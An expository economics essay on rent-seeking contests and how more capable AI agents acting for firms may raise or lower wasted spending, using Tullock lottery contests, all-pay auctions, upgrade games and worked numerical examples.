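# When more capable agents waste value by overinvesting in competition

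## What a contest is and how value is lost in one

In economics, a contest is a situation in which rivals spend resources to raise their chance of winning a prize and do not recover them if they lose. Lawsuits, election campaigns, patent races and applications for research grants are examples. Economists study contests largely because they can be wasteful. Each rival has a good reason to spend, but much of the spending only offsets what the others spend. Companies can now use AI agents, which are programs that plan and act on someone's behalf, to do some of this competing, and it is unclear whether better agents reduce the waste or increase it.

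For example, before 1982 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates the US airwaves, gave radio licences away after hearings in which officials compared the applicants. In the economist Paul Milgrom's account, cited in Penn State's *FCC Spectrum Auction Data*, lawyers and lobbyists at these hearings argued over whose client most deserved something valuable and free. Suppose that four firms apply for one licence, worth $10 million to whichever firm gets it, and that each puts $2 million of lawyers' and engineers' time into its case. The licence is the prize. The filings, testimony and meetings are the firms' *effort*, and the $2 million each firm pays for it is its *spending*. The distinction matters once machines do the work, because if software drafts filings at a tenth of the old price, a firm can file ten times as much for the same money.

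When the hearing ends, the winner is $8 million better off and the three losers are down $2 million each. Together the four firms gain $2 million from a licence worth $10 million. This $2 million is the *surplus*, which is the value of the prize and of anything useful made along the way, minus all spending and harm to bystanders. The *dissipation rate* is total spending divided by the value of the prize, here 0.8. *On Rent Dissipation in Dynamic Multi-battle Contests* (Deng, Fu and colleagues, 2026) uses the same ratio for contests that run over many rounds. A rate above 1 means the rivals together spent more than the prize is worth, which economists call *overdissipation*.

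Firms seldom argue their own cases. When a lawyer, a lobbyist or an AI agent competes on behalf of a person or firm, that person or firm is the *principal*. The principal receives the prize if the agent wins and pays for the agent's effort even if it loses.

### Where the idea came from

Until the 1960s, economists mostly measured the harm of a monopoly by the sales lost because of its higher price. They treated the monopolist's extra profit as a transfer from customers to owners, not a loss. Tullock (2003), in *The Origin Rent-Seeking Concept*, recalls two such estimates for the United States that put the loss at 0.07 and 0.01 percent of national product, which was embarrassingly small for a problem that so many economists had denounced.

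Gordon Tullock argued in 1967 that firms will pay to get a monopoly profit. Suppose a firm earns almost nothing under competition but would earn $100 as a monopolist. If it can force its rivals out by investing $99, it will. Its books then show a profit of $1, so the profit figures leave out nearly all of the damage. Tullock was mainly thinking of money that firms spend to win protection from governments, and he compared this spending with theft. The theft itself only transfers property, but value is lost because thieves put time and tools into stealing and their victims spend money on locks. Hillman and Long (2017) point out in *Rent Seeking* that the loss comes before the theft, while the would-be thieves are preparing and nobody yet knows which of them will succeed.

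Three journals rejected the paper, the first and third as wrong and the second because its ideas were already well known. The obscure journal that finally accepted it added the word "Theft" to the title.

Anne Krueger's 1974 paper *The Political Economy of the Rent-Seeking Society* gave rent seeking its name. A rent is income from a privilege that open competition would eliminate, and rent seeking is the use of resources to obtain one. Krueger's main example was import licences, in countries where they were worth, by rough estimates, several percent of national income or more. Firms competed differently depending on how the government allocated the licences. When licences were given in proportion to factory capacity, a firm could gain by building plant it had no use for. When they were given in proportion to importers' applications, too many small importers entered the trade. When officials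 decided case by case, firms competed through trips to the capital, offices there, jobs for officials' relatives, and bribes. The number of licences could stay the same despite all this effort. Subsidies could lead to similar waste. In Turkey, according to *Anne O. Krueger* on the economics reference site Econlib, exporters shipped stones and dumped them overboard to collect an export subsidy.

What was still missing was a way to calculate how much rivals would spend. Tullock supplied one in 1980. Corchón, in *The theory of contests*, breaks the resulting kind of model into its parts: a set of contestants, the actions open to them, a prize, the cost of each action, and a rule that turns everyone's actions into chances of winning. Tullock's rule for two rivals with efforts x and y gives the first one a chance of

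xʳ / (xʳ + yʳ).

The exponent r is the contest's *decisiveness*, meaning how strongly an advantage in effort raises the chance of winning. With r = 0, effort has no effect and two rival firms have even chances. If one firm makes twice the effort of the other, it wins two times in three with r = 1 and eight times in nine with r = 3. The case r = 1 is the *lottery contest*, or Tullock contest, in which the chance of winning equals one's share of total effort, as if each unit of effort were a raffle ticket. As r grows without limit, the contest becomes an *all-pay auction*, in which the highest bidder always wins and every bidder pays its bid.

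Tullock meant the model to cover court trials and "any other two-party conflict" (quoted in Sorokin and Matros, 2026). That may have been too ambitious. *Suppression and Empowerment in Contests*, the paper by Sorokin and Matros, shows that in Tullock's formula extra effort by the side that is ahead always makes the other side's effort less effective, whatever the value of r. In a patent race where discoveries leak out, the leader's research can help the laggard instead. Results from the standard model therefore apply to a large family of contests, but not to all of them.

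### Waste without mistakes

It is tempting to think that contestants who waste half of a prize must have miscalculated. They need not have. The standard prediction for a contest is its *Nash equilibrium*, a set of strategies from which no contestant gains by changing only its own. Take a lottery contest between two players for a prize of $8:

- In the Nash equilibrium each player spends $2, so together they use up $4, or 50 percent of the prize.
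- In an experiment with this prize the players spent $2.24 each on average, so together they used up $4.48, or 56 percent.

The experiment is from Millner and Pratt (1989), and *The solution to the Tullock rent-seeking game when R > 2* (Baye, Kovenock and de Vries, 1994) reports both figures. The 48-cent difference is *overbidding*, which means spending more than the Nash equilibrium predicts. The other $4 is not a mistake by either player, but it is still *overinvestment*, which means spending more than is best for everyone affected, because effort in this game only changes the odds.

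If the rival spends $2, a player does best by also spending $2, which earns $2.00 on average after costs. Spending $1 wins a third of the time and earns $1.67, and spending $3 earns $1.80. Both players would do better if each spent $1, because each would earn $3. But a player who expects the rival to spend $1 can earn $3.33 by spending $2, and the rival can reason the same way.

In equilibrium, rational contestants together do not spend more on average than the prize is worth. Any contestant can stay out and lose nothing, so none expects a loss. Their expected gains add up to the prize minus their expected total spending, and since none of these gains is negative, that spending cannot exceed the prize. Baye and colleagues use this argument to show that overdissipation never occurs in a Nash equilibrium of Tullock's two-player game, even when r is above 2, where earlier formulas had seemed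 to predict it. Total spending can still exceed the prize in a single round of an all-pay auction, because the equilibrium bids are partly random. Hillman and Long point out that a group of contestants overspends on average only when some emotion or irrationality is involved.

A high dissipation rate is not always bad. Corchón distinguishes fights over a monopoly right, which a government concerned with welfare would stop, from contests such as research and development, which it might subsidise. *Optimal sequential contests* (Hinnosaar, 2018) likewise treats lobbying effort as something to minimise and research effort as something to encourage. If the four firms in the licence example had spent their $8 million on experiments that others could build on, the value of that knowledge would count towards the surplus, but the dissipation rate would still be 0.8.

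### What is used up and what only changes hands

The FCC replaced its hearings with lotteries in 1982 and began to hold auctions in 1994. Its first 14 auctions, by the FCC's own count, brought in more than $13.6 billion for the US Treasury. That money moved from the winning firms to the government and left the country's stock of labour, machines and electricity unchanged, so it is not a social loss. Society loses the real resources used in a contest, such as the time of lawyers and of engineers who prepare exhibits, and the computers that run bidding models, when these could have been put to other uses. Delay also wastes value, because a frequency carries no calls until it is assigned. Hearings took 720 days on average, lotteries 412 and auctions 233. The Congressional Budget Office, which advises the US Congress, judged that auctions had distributed licences at a low cost compared with either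 alternative.

The same dissipation rate can therefore mean very different losses to society. If the bidders in an all-pay auction pay a government exactly what the prize is worth, the rate is 1, but society has lost almost nothing. If they spend the same sum on rival advertising campaigns instead, the rate is still 1, but society has lost as much as the prize was worth. Spending is often a mix of the two. For example, a firm that pays for an AI agent pays partly for chips, electricity and engineers' time, which are real costs, and partly for the supplier's profit, which is a transfer.

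Even a transfer can set off a contest to be the one who receives it. In Krueger's example, the transfer is a bribe from a businessman to an official. Jobs that bring in bribes are worth competing for, so people collect the required degrees or stay unemployed while they wait for an appointment. Tollison (2012), in *The economic theory of rent seeking*, states the general principle that transfers become social costs when people use real resources to capture them.

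### What "more capable" can mean

*Capability* is whatever lets an agent compete better. The word covers at least six different changes, some of which may raise waste while others lower it.

The most obvious change is that effort becomes cheaper, because an agent writes a grant proposal or legal brief for less than a person would charge. *Optimal Large-Contest Design* (2026) mentions a surge in research funding proposals that observers have linked to AI, and suggests that AI might bring the cost of effort close to zero. The saving may not apply equally to all kinds of effort. In the model of *Performance Manipulation* (2026), AI makes routine, "mechanistic" effort more productive, while creative effort still depends on the contestant's own expertise.

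Agents can also keep the cost of each extra unit of effort from rising. A person's twelfth hour of work in a day is harder than the first, but a firm that runs twelve copies of an agent pays roughly twelve times the price of one. *How Wasteful is Signaling?* (2026) models the cost of effort in a Tullock contest as effort raised to a power γ, so ten units of effort cost ten times as much as one when γ is 1 and a hundred times as much when γ is 2. The dissipation rate falls as γ rises, because steep costs discourage effort. Agents that flatten the cost curve remove this deterrent, even if the first unit of effort costs the same as before.

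Effort can also become more decisive, which means r rises. This depends on both the contest and the contestants. Legal effort is more decisive when the judge can tell a good brief from a slightly better one. It is presumably also more decisive when an agent's work varies less from day to day, because luck then affects the result less.

Better strategic reasoning means predicting rivals well and choosing the best reply. In the $8 experiment, reasoning exactly to the equilibrium would have saved the two players 48 cents out of $4.48. Agents that also found a way to hold back together could save far more, but choosing best replies wouldn't be enough, because each agent would still gain by breaking the arrangement.

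Any of this can attract more entrants. An application that takes a team a month attracts only firms with decent odds, but if an agent can produce it overnight, firms with poor odds may as well apply too. Similarly, Krueger's small importers entered because the licensing rule made it profitable for another firm to apply.

Capability can also change how evenly matched rivals are, depending on who gets it. *Asymmetries in Rent-Seeking* (Dari-Mattiacci, Langlais and colleagues, 2013) examines contests between players who differ in strength, measured by how much an extra unit of effort brings them. In the contests that Deng and colleagues study, a large lead discourages effort on both sides, because the laggard has little hope of winning and the leader can win without trying hard. An agent that only the strongest firm can afford could therefore lead both sides to compete less. If the same agent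 is then sold to every firm, the rivals may be evenly matched again and have strong reason to compete.

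## The lottery contest, and which kinds of capability raise waste

An agent that makes effort cheaper and an agent that helps a weak firm catch up with a strong one may both count as more capable, but they affect waste differently. The lottery contest is simple enough that we can calculate these effects exactly, changing one thing at a time. We start with a prize worth $100 and identical rivals.

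### The equilibrium

Suppose that n rivals compete for a prize of value V and that each unit of effort costs c. By Tullock's rule, rival i with effort xᵢ wins with probability

pᵢ = xᵢʳ / (x₁ʳ + x₂ʳ + … + xₙʳ),

so its average gain is pᵢV − cxᵢ.

A rival has found its best effort when making 1 percent more would cost exactly as much as it brings in. The cost is 1 percent of its spending, cxᵢ. In return, its chance of winning rises by r × pᵢ × (1 − pᵢ) percentage points. The last factor is there because a contestant who already holds most of the raffle tickets mainly competes with itself. With r = 1 and even chances between two rivals, the rise is a quarter of a percentage point, which is worth 25 cents when the prize is $100. Setting the cost equal to the benefit gives

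cxᵢ = r pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)V.

Identical rivals make identical efforts in equilibrium. Corchón proves this for values of r up to 1. If one rival did less than another, an extra unit of effort would be worth more to the one doing less. Both pay the same price for that unit, so they could not both be at their best effort. Each rival therefore wins with probability 1/n and spends r(n − 1)V/n², and together they spend

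r(n − 1)V/n.

With a prize of $100 and r = 1, this comes to:

| Rivals | Each spends | All spend together | Each gains on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | $25 | $50 | $25 |
| 4 | $18.75 | $75 | $6.25 |
| 10 | $9 | $90 | $1 |

The formula holds when r is at most n/(n − 1). Above that value, each rival would spend more than its share of the prize, V/n, and would do better not to compete.

These percentages look high compared with real lobbying, where firms often spend a tiny fraction of what they stand to win. Economists call this the Tullock paradox. Dickson, MacKenzie and Sekeris (2022), in *Rent Dissipation in Simple Tullock Contests*, offer one explanation, which is that contestants may value each further dollar less as their winnings grow. If the value of winnings rises with their square root, for example, a prize four times as large attracts only twice the effort, and the dissipation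 rate halves. So the lottery contest probably predicts the direction of a change better than the amount of money real firms would waste.

Better strategic reasoning has no effect in these formulas, which already assume it. The other kinds of capability do change something.

### Cheaper effort

Total spending does not depend on the unit cost c. If a new agent cuts the cost of a unit of effort from $1 to 10 cents for both rivals, each makes 250 units instead of 25 and still spends $25.

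This happens because the chances of winning under Tullock's rule depend only on relative effort. If everyone's effort grows tenfold, everyone's chances stay the same. The rivals are in effect choosing budgets, and as long as both pay the same price per unit of effort, the same two budgets give the same chances whatever that price is. A firm that kept its effort at 25 units to save money would win only one time in eleven against a rival making 250 units.

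*Search Contests* (2026) reaches a similar result with a quite different model. Employers each look for a new hire and pay for every applicant they examine, and the employer with the best hire wins a prize. If they can examine as many applicants as they like, their total spending on search equals the prize. This is true whatever it costs to examine an applicant, as long as the prize is worth more than the total cost of every employer examining one. A firm whose agent generates many candidate designs and submits the best one is in much the same position.

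Cheaper effort does save money when there is a ceiling on useful effort, because the rivals can't keep increasing their effort as its cost falls. Suppose an organiser accepts at most 100 units from each of the two rivals. At 10 cents a unit, both go up to the ceiling, and they spend $20 between them instead of $50. If AI brings the cost of effort close to zero, as *Optimal Large-Contest Design* suggests it might, spending in a contest with a ceiling also falls close to zero.

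Cheaper effort can also raise spending. Corchón describes rules under which the chance of winning depends on the difference between the two efforts rather than their ratio. A lead of ten units then counts the same at 20 against 10 as at 1,010 against 1,000. Suppose that when the rivals are level, one more unit of effort is worth 50 cents to either of them. If effort costs $1 a unit, neither makes any, and each has an equal chance of winning. At 10 cents a unit, making no effort is no longer an equilibrium, so the lower price leads to spending where there was none.

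### Costs that stop rising steeply

A flatter cost curve, unlike a lower price, does raise spending. When effort x costs xᵞ and γ is 2, making 1 percent more effort costs 2 percent more money, so a contestant stops at half the spending it would reach if γ were 1. The dissipation rate in *How Wasteful is Signaling?* for a lottery contest with such costs is

(1/γ) × (n − 1)/n.

Two rivals spend $25 in total when γ is 2 and $50 when γ is 1. If people's costs rise with the square of their effort and a firm can copy an agent at a constant price, replacing people with agents doubles the waste. The exponent of 2 for people is only an illustration, but waste would rise with any exponent above 1.

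Steep costs offer more protection when there are many rivals. With γ = 2, ten rivals spend $45, and no number of rivals ever spends more than $50. With γ = 1, a hundred rivals spend $99. (Signalling contests, in which effort serves to reveal ability, lack this protection, since steeper costs there leave the share wasted unchanged.)

A real cost curve may not have the same exponent at every level of effort. Dickson and colleagues show that what matters is the curve's steepness at the level rivals actually choose, measured as the percentage by which cost rises when effort rises by 1 percent. An agent might therefore make the first drafts of a legal brief almost free but have little effect on waste, if a senior partner must still check every filing and the partner's time is the limiting factor.

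Costs can even rise more slowly than effort, for example when a firm sets up an agent once and then reuses it. With γ = 0.8, ten times the effort costs only 6.3 times as much, and two rivals spend $62.50, which is more than they would at a constant price per unit.

### More decisive effort

Spending grows in proportion to r. Two rivals together spend $25 when r is 0.5, $50 when r is 1, $75 when r is 1.5 and the full $100 when r is 2.

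When r is above 2, no pair of fixed efforts is an equilibrium. *The Complexity of Tullock Contests* (2024) proves this by showing that a contestant finds it worthwhile to take part only if it supplies more than half of the total effort, which two contestants cannot both do. A single active contestant is not an equilibrium either, because with nobody to beat it would keep cutting its effort towards zero. The rivals must therefore randomise, and Baye and colleagues show that an equilibrium of this kind exists. *From Monopoly to Competition* (Deng, Gafni and colleagues, 2021) explains that the rivals then gain nothing on average, so their combined spending averages $100. Making effort still more decisive cannot add to the average waste, because that spending already equals the full value of the prize.

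With more rivals, total spending reaches the value of the prize at a lower r: 4/3 for four rivals and 10/9 for ten. A more decisive contest may deter some contestants, but this does not reduce total spending much. *Extractive Contest Design* (Kawamori, 2020) studies contests with more potential contestants than can profitably take part. With ten of them and r = 4/3, there is an equilibrium in which four spend $25 each and six stay out, so total spending equals the prize. In another equilibrium, only three compete, and they spend about $89 in total.

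The size of the prize can also affect the dissipation rate, depending on how luck enters. In the lottery contest with a constant price per unit of effort, the dissipation rate is the same for a prize of $100 and a prize of $1 million. *Success functions in large contests* (Azrieli and Chambers, 2024) considers very large contests in which performance is effort plus luck and everyone above a cutoff wins. In these contests, the benefit of an extra unit of effort is proportional to the prize. If costs rise with the square of effort, doubling the prize doubles everyone's effort and quadruples their spending, so the dissipation rate doubles, at least until contestants begin to drop out.

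### More entrants

The first few additional entrants add most of the extra waste. A third contestant adds $16.67 to total spending, while an eleventh adds 91 cents. Existing contestants each spend less when another enters, but the newcomer spends more than the others save in total.

But more competition does not always reduce individual spending. When the number of draws is limited and competitors still make some profit, *Search Contests* finds that an extra competitor has two opposite effects. It divides the prize among more claimants, which discourages search, and it forces each player to gamble more aggressively to win. When search costs are low, the second effect is larger and each player becomes more selective.

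When agents bring in new entrants by cutting the cost of entry, the result depends on where that cost starts. In the lottery contest with r = 1, each of n rivals gains $100/n² on average before paying to enter. Suppose that firms decide one after another whether to enter:

- If entry costs $30, one firm enters. A second would expect to gain only $25 in the contest, so it stays out. The first firm wins without a fight, and the total loss is $30.
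- If entry costs $20, two firms enter. They lose $40 on entry and $50 on the contest, which makes $90.
- If entry costs $1, ten firms enter. They lose $10 on entry and $90 on the contest, which is the whole prize.
- If entry costs 1 cent, a hundred firms enter. They lose $1 on entry and $99 on the contest.

Lowering the entry cost can triple the waste if the old cost kept out all but one firm. Once many firms are competing, lowering it further mostly shifts the waste from entry costs to spending on the contest itself.

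### Unequal rivals

Now let the rivals' unit costs differ, with r back at 1. Two rivals always spend the same amount of money, however unequal they are, because p₁(1 − p₁) and p₂(1 − p₂) are the same number when the two chances add up to 1. The rival with the lower unit cost simply gets more effort for its money. Total spending is

2c₁c₂V/(c₁ + c₂)².

If one firm pays $1 per unit of effort and the other pays $3, the first makes three times the effort and wins three times out of four. Each spends $18.75, for a total of $37.50, which is less than the $50 that two equal rivals would spend together.

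Suppose both firms start with a cost of $3 a unit, and one gets an agent that lowers its cost to $1. Waste falls from $50 to $37.50. That firm's average gain rises from $25 to $56.25, while its rival's falls to $6.25. When the rival gets the same agent, waste returns to $50 and each firm's average gain to $25, so both are worse off if they had to pay for the agents. An agent that cut unit cost to a tenth would reduce waste further, to about $16.50, but only for as long as one firm had it and the other didn't.

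In larger fields, some firms drop out. *Guiding Worker Self-Selection in Crowdsourcing Contests* (Thach, Chan and colleagues, 2026) restates the theorem that gives each contestant's effort and determines who drops out. Take four firms that each pay $3 per unit of effort and together spend $75. If two of them get the $1 agent, those two make 50 units of effort in total. For either of the others, a first unit of effort would now be worth $2 and cost $3, so they drop out and total spending falls to $50. If all four get the agent, total spending returns to $75.

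Making a contest more decisive can also lower spending when the rivals are unequal. Between equal rivals, going from a lottery contest to an all-pay auction raises average spending from $50 to $100. Between rivals with unit costs of $1 and $3, the same change lowers it from $37.50 to about $33. A large lead discourages both firms more when the weaker one cannot win by luck. Agents that remove luck from a contest are therefore most wasteful when every firm has one.

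### When effort harms or helps bystanders

When the cost of effort falls from $1 to 10 cents a unit, two rivals still spend $50, but they make 500 units of effort instead of 50, and each unit may affect other people. Each extra grant application, for instance, takes up a reviewer's time. But a losing entry can also be useful. Thach and colleagues point out that the organiser of a machine-learning contest can combine several entrants' classifiers into a stronger one.

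With a $100 prize and $50 of spending, the surplus is as follows:

| Effect of each unit on bystanders | Surplus with 50 units at $1 | Surplus with 500 units at 10 cents |
|---|---|---|
| 20 cents of harm | $40 | −$50 |
| None | $50 | $50 |
| 20 cents of benefit | $60 | $150 |

The dissipation rate is 0.5 in all six cases, but in the worst of them society would be better off without the prize. With two rivals, this happens whenever a unit of effort does more harm than it costs the contestant. If each unit does 20 cents of harm, society gains from the prize when effort costs $1 a unit but loses when it costs 10 cents. A fall in the cost of effort can therefore turn a tolerable nuisance into a serious problem, even if each unit does the same harm as before.

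An agent's effort may differ in kind from a person's, so each unit may also have a different effect on bystanders. If the benefit per unit falls from 20 cents to 5 cents because many of the 500 entries resemble each other, the total benefit still rises from $10 to $25. If it falls to 1 cent, the total drops to $5. If the rivals' spending stays the same, greater capability raises the surplus when each dollar they spend does bystanders more good, or less harm, than before.

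Contestants ignore effects on bystanders when they choose their effort, but they do consider effects on the prize. Corchón analyses contests in which effort makes the prize more valuable. Suppose that each unit of effort adds 5 cents to the prize. In this model a contestant gets back, on average, the value that its effort adds, so a unit that costs $1 has a net price of 95 cents. Two rivals make about 53 units of effort. When the cost falls to 10 cents, the net price falls to 5 cents, and they make 1,000 units, spending $100 on a prize that has grown from $100 to $150. The dissipation rate rises from about 0.51 to 0.67, but the rivals together still gain $50, because their spending has risen by as much as the value of the prize.

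### What an organiser can change

Whoever sets the rules of a contest can offset some of these changes, but may not want to. A manager who runs a sales competition, or a politician who collects contributions, benefits from the contestants' effort. Competition between organisers may not help, even though contestants should prefer an easy contest that leaves them more of the prize. Deng, Gafni and colleagues study organisers who each want as much effort as possible and who choose their rules before contestants decide where to compete. Demanding contests attract fewer people, but the extra effort from those who enter more than makes up for this, so it is an equilibrium for every organiser to choose the rules that extract the most effort.

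An organiser who wants less waste can split the prize. Suppose four rivals compete in a lottery contest for two prizes of $50 instead of one of $100, and the organiser draws the second winner from the three who did not win the first prize. The rivals spend about $58 in total instead of $75, because the same effort gives a contestant who misses the first prize a chance at the second. Deng, Gafni and colleagues report that a single prize usually produces the most effort in the models economists have studied, though the results vary when the cost of effort rises steeply or when contestants value each extra dollar less than the last.

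The organiser can also make the outcome more random by lowering r, for example by grading applications coarsely and drawing lots among those with the same grade. Halving r from 1 to 0.5 halves spending. Awarding the prize by pure chance half of the time has the same effect, because contestants then compete for only half of its value. Neither measure has a drawback when the rivals are identical, but if one of them would make better use of the prize, both measures make that rival win less often.

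Hiding contestants' efforts from their rivals can reduce waste. In the contests above, everyone chooses effort without seeing the others' choices. When contestants move in turn and can see earlier efforts, the early ones work harder to discourage the later ones. This doesn't change total spending with two identical players, but with three it raises the total from about $67 to about $79. Hinnosaar calculates that five players moving in turn make more effort than 24 moving at once, and that 14 moving in turn make more than 16,000 moving at once. A public leaderboard is therefore a good idea when effort is useful, as in a research competition, but not when it is wasted. Agents that monitor rivals closely might have the same effect as a leaderboard, even if the organiser publishes nothing.

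*Rigging the lobbying process* (Baye, Kovenock and de Vries, 1993) shows that excluding the strongest contestant from an all-pay auction can increase total spending. Suppose three firms value a licence at $100, $50 and $45. The third bids nothing, and the other two spend an average of $37.50 in total. If the organiser excludes the first firm, the remaining two are nearly equal and spend an average of $42.75 in total. Gale and Stegeman (1994) argue in *Exclusion in All-Pay Auctions* that a politician who wants contributions would do better to let the strongest firm compete but require it to win by a set margin. In this example, a margin of almost $50 would raise average total spending to nearly $87.50.

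Fang (2002), in *Lottery versus All-Pay Auction Models of Lobbying*, proves that the exclusion result does not hold in the lottery contest. The same three firms would spend about $38 in total in a lottery contest, and without the first firm the other two would spend about $24. Excluding the first firm therefore reduces waste, but it also reduces the surplus from about $42 to $24, because the licence then always goes to a firm that values it at most half as much as the first firm does.

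Limits on what each contestant may spend can backfire for a similar reason. *Caps on Political Lobbying* (Che and Gale, 1998) models lobbying as an all-pay auction. Suppose the stronger of two lobbyists values the prize at $100 and the weaker at $50. Without a cap, they spend a total of $37.50 on average. With a cap of $24, the stronger lobbyist can no longer outbid the weaker one, who can get an even chance of winning by bidding $24. Both therefore bid $24, and total spending rises to $48. If all of this spending is waste, the surplus falls from $50 to $27. Compared with no cap, a much tighter cap of $10 reduces total spending to $20 and raises the surplus to $55, even though the weaker lobbyist now wins half the time.

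How far this applies outside the model depends on the contest and the cap. Fang shows that a cap cannot raise total spending in the lottery contest. With the same two lobbyists and a cap of $15, the weaker one spends slightly more than without the cap, but the total falls from about $33 to $27. Responding to Che and Gale, Kaplan and Wettstein (2005) argue that many caps are not rigid. Baseball and basketball teams in the United States can exceed the salary cap if they pay a luxury tax, and such a cap does not raise total spending in their model. Che and Gale (2006) reply that even a flexible cap can raise spending if it puts the rivals on more equal terms. For AI agents, a limit on the number of submissions is probably close to rigid, while a limit on computing time may be easier to get around.

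Caps can also attract new contestants, because a small group has a better chance when large ones cannot outspend it. Drazen, Limão and Stratmann test this in *Political Contribution Caps and Lobby Formation*, using data from US states that limited contributions by political action committees, the organisations through which interest groups fund candidates. Very strict limits reduced the number of committees, but most states had looser limits, which increased it.

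## Buying stronger agents, and selecting agents that win

The formulas for the lottery contest take each rival's unit cost as given, but firms partly choose their unit costs when they decide which AI agent to buy. Two firms that each choose sensibly can both end up worse off. Firms and developers also keep the agents that beat their rivals, and this selection can raise spending above the Nash equilibrium.

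### The upgrade game

Take again the two firms that compete for $100 at a unit cost of $3, but suppose that the agent that lowers this cost to $1 now carries a fee, F. Each firm decides before the contest whether to buy it, sees whether the other has upgraded and then chooses its effort. With the fee subtracted, a firm's average earnings are:

| | Rival does not upgrade | Rival upgrades |
|---|---|---|
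| Firm does not upgrade | $25 | $6.25 |
| Firm upgrades | $56.25 − F | $25 − F |

Before the fee, upgrading adds $31.25 to a firm's earnings if the rival has not upgraded and $18.75 if it has. If the fee is below $18.75, upgrading is therefore a dominant strategy, meaning it is the better choice whatever the rival does. With a fee of $15, both firms upgrade and each earns $10 instead of $25. Together they still spend $50 on the contest, plus $30 on agents, which uses up $80 of the $100.

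The firms can't solve this by promising each other not to upgrade, because either would earn $41.25 by breaking the promise and only $25 by keeping it. *The AI Layoff Trap* (2026) makes the same point about automation, which saves each firm money but reduces demand for every firm's products because workers lose wages. When automating is each firm's best choice whatever the others do, only a binding agreement can stop it.

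The total loss rises and falls as the fee changes:

| Fee | Firms that upgrade | Fees paid | Contest spending | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $35 | None | $0 | $50 | $50 |
| $25 | One | $25 | $37.50 | $62.50 |
| $15 | Both | $30 | $50 | $80 |
| $5 | Both | $10 | $50 | $60 |

Once one firm has upgraded at a fee of $25, the other won't, because it would pay $25 to gain only $18.75. (There is also an equilibrium in which each firm upgrades with probability one half, and the total then averages $68.75.) If the fee falls to $15, the second firm upgrades too and waste rises. Further cuts reduce waste, because both firms are already buying the agent and pay less for it.

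Any profit in the fee is only a transfer to the supplier. A supplier with no competitors and negligible costs could charge both firms just under $18.75. Each would then earn barely more than $6.25, which is what it would earn if it alone had no agent. The supplier could collect more by auctioning the agent to only one firm. The winner would earn $56.25 from the contest and the loser $6.25, so each firm would bid up to $50. The firms would be no better off, but society would lose less because they would spend only $37.50 on the contest itself.

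### Theories of investment before a contest

Economists have studied this kind of decision mostly in the all-pay auction, where the results are quite different. Münster (2006), in *Contests with Investment*, lets two identical players invest to lower their costs before they bid. With the numbers above and a fee of $15, the outcomes are:

- If neither firm upgrades, they spend $100 on average and earn nothing.
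- If one upgrades, it earns about $52 after the fee and its rival earns nothing. Total spending, including the fee, is about $48.
- If both upgrade, they again spend $100 on the contest, and each loses its $15 fee.

A firm whose rival has upgraded gains nothing by catching up, since equal rivals in an all-pay auction earn nothing. So there is an equilibrium in which only one firm upgrades, and waste falls by half. But each firm would rather be the one that upgrades, and nothing in the game determines which one does. Münster finds a second equilibrium in which each firm upgrades with a probability of 77.5 percent, and on average the two use up the whole prize.

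In the lottery contest, by contrast, equal rivals still earn $25 each, so catching up is worth paying for. Münster notes that identical players also invest equally in Matthias Kräkel's 2004 model of a Tullock contest. Buying the same agent at the same price can therefore raise waste from $50 to $80 in a contest with a lot of luck and cut it from $100 to $48 in a contest with no luck.

*Investment and endogenous efficiency in a contest* (Clark, Kundu and Nilssen, 2025) finds that at most one player invests before an all-pay auction, where losers also pay their bids, even when the two players value the prize differently. The investor can be the player who values the prize less, and the investment then gives that player the advantage. When losers do not pay their bids, firms may instead invest too little. *Investment Incentives in Procurement Auctions* (Arozamena and Cantillon, 1999) studies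 the sealed-bid auctions that buyers use to choose suppliers, and concludes that firms hold back on cutting costs because they expect rivals to respond by bidding more aggressively.

All of this depends on rivals seeing each other's investments. When they can't, the players in Münster's model always use up the full prize. In the lottery contest, secrecy makes firms willing to pay more for the agent. When a firm visibly falls behind, it benefits because the leader cuts its effort from 25 units to 18.75. If the firm skips the upgrade in secret, the leader stays at 25 units and the firm earns only $1.80, so it would pay up to $23.20 for the upgrade.

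In the upgrade game, one firm's purchase makes the agent less valuable to the other, but one side's investment can also give the other more reason to invest. *The Adversarial Discount* (2026) models an attacker and a defender in computer security. The attacker can pay a fixed fee to adopt AI and use it to wear down the defender's AI systems. When the defender invests more, the attacker has more to wear down, which can make investing more worthwhile for the attacker.

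### Lasting leads and useful upgrades

If only one firm pays the $15 fee to upgrade, the firms together use up $52.50 in a single contest, slightly more than if neither had upgraded. But if they compete for a new $100 prize every year and the rival can't get the agent for five years, they use up $202.50 over that time, compared with $250 if neither had upgraded and $280 if both had.

A lead can also last because the firm that is behind gives up. Suppose that two agents go on sale before the contest, one after the other, and that each costs $15 and cuts the buyer's unit cost to a third of what it was. If both firms bought both agents, each would pay $30 in fees to earn $25 from the contest. If only one firm buys the first agent, the other will not find the second worth buying, but it still earns $1. In one equilibrium, one firm buys both agents and the other buys neither. Together they use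 up $48, less than the $80 they use up when only one agent is for sale. But the firms could also decide at random whether to buy the first agent, as in Münster's second equilibrium, and would then use up about $96 on average.

Real contestants may not spend less when one of them has an advantage. *Heterogeneity in Rent-Seeking Contests with Multiple Stages* reports laboratory experiments with elimination contests in which players had different costs. Theory predicted that these differences would reduce spending, but they increased it in every treatment.

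An upgrade may also be useful outside the contest. If the $15 agent saves each firm $15 on its ordinary work, the firms are no worse off than before. The extra effort in the contest might instead benefit bystanders. When both firms upgrade, their combined effort rises from about 17 units to 50, so the benefit makes up for the $30 in fees if each extra unit is worth at least 90 cents to them.

Investors can spend too much even on a useful upgrade. *Janus-Faced Technological Progress and the Arms Race in the Education of Humans* (Kuhle, 2026) studies investment in skill, whose return comes partly from higher productivity and partly from outcompeting others. If half of the return on the last dollar invested comes from productivity, society gains 50 cents for each dollar the investor gains. Investors therefore spend too much whenever some of the return comes at others' expense. Kuhle applies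 the argument to both students and companies that train AI models.

### Why selection can favour overspending

So far each firm has compared its options and chosen the most profitable. But a firm may instead keep whichever agents outperformed their rivals, and a developer may train agents by the same criterion. To predict the result, economists borrowed a concept from biology, the *evolutionarily stable strategy*, which is a behaviour that no rare alternative can displace once everyone has adopted it.

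A single deviator noticeably affects the others' average results in a small population, but not in a very large one. *Evolutionarily stable strategies for a finite population and a variable contest size* (Schaffer, 1988) therefore adapts the definition of stability for finite populations, so that a strategy is stable if a lone deviator never ends up with more than those who stay with it. Schaffer showed that stable behaviour is then "spiteful", because it lowers competitors' earnings as well as raising one's own.

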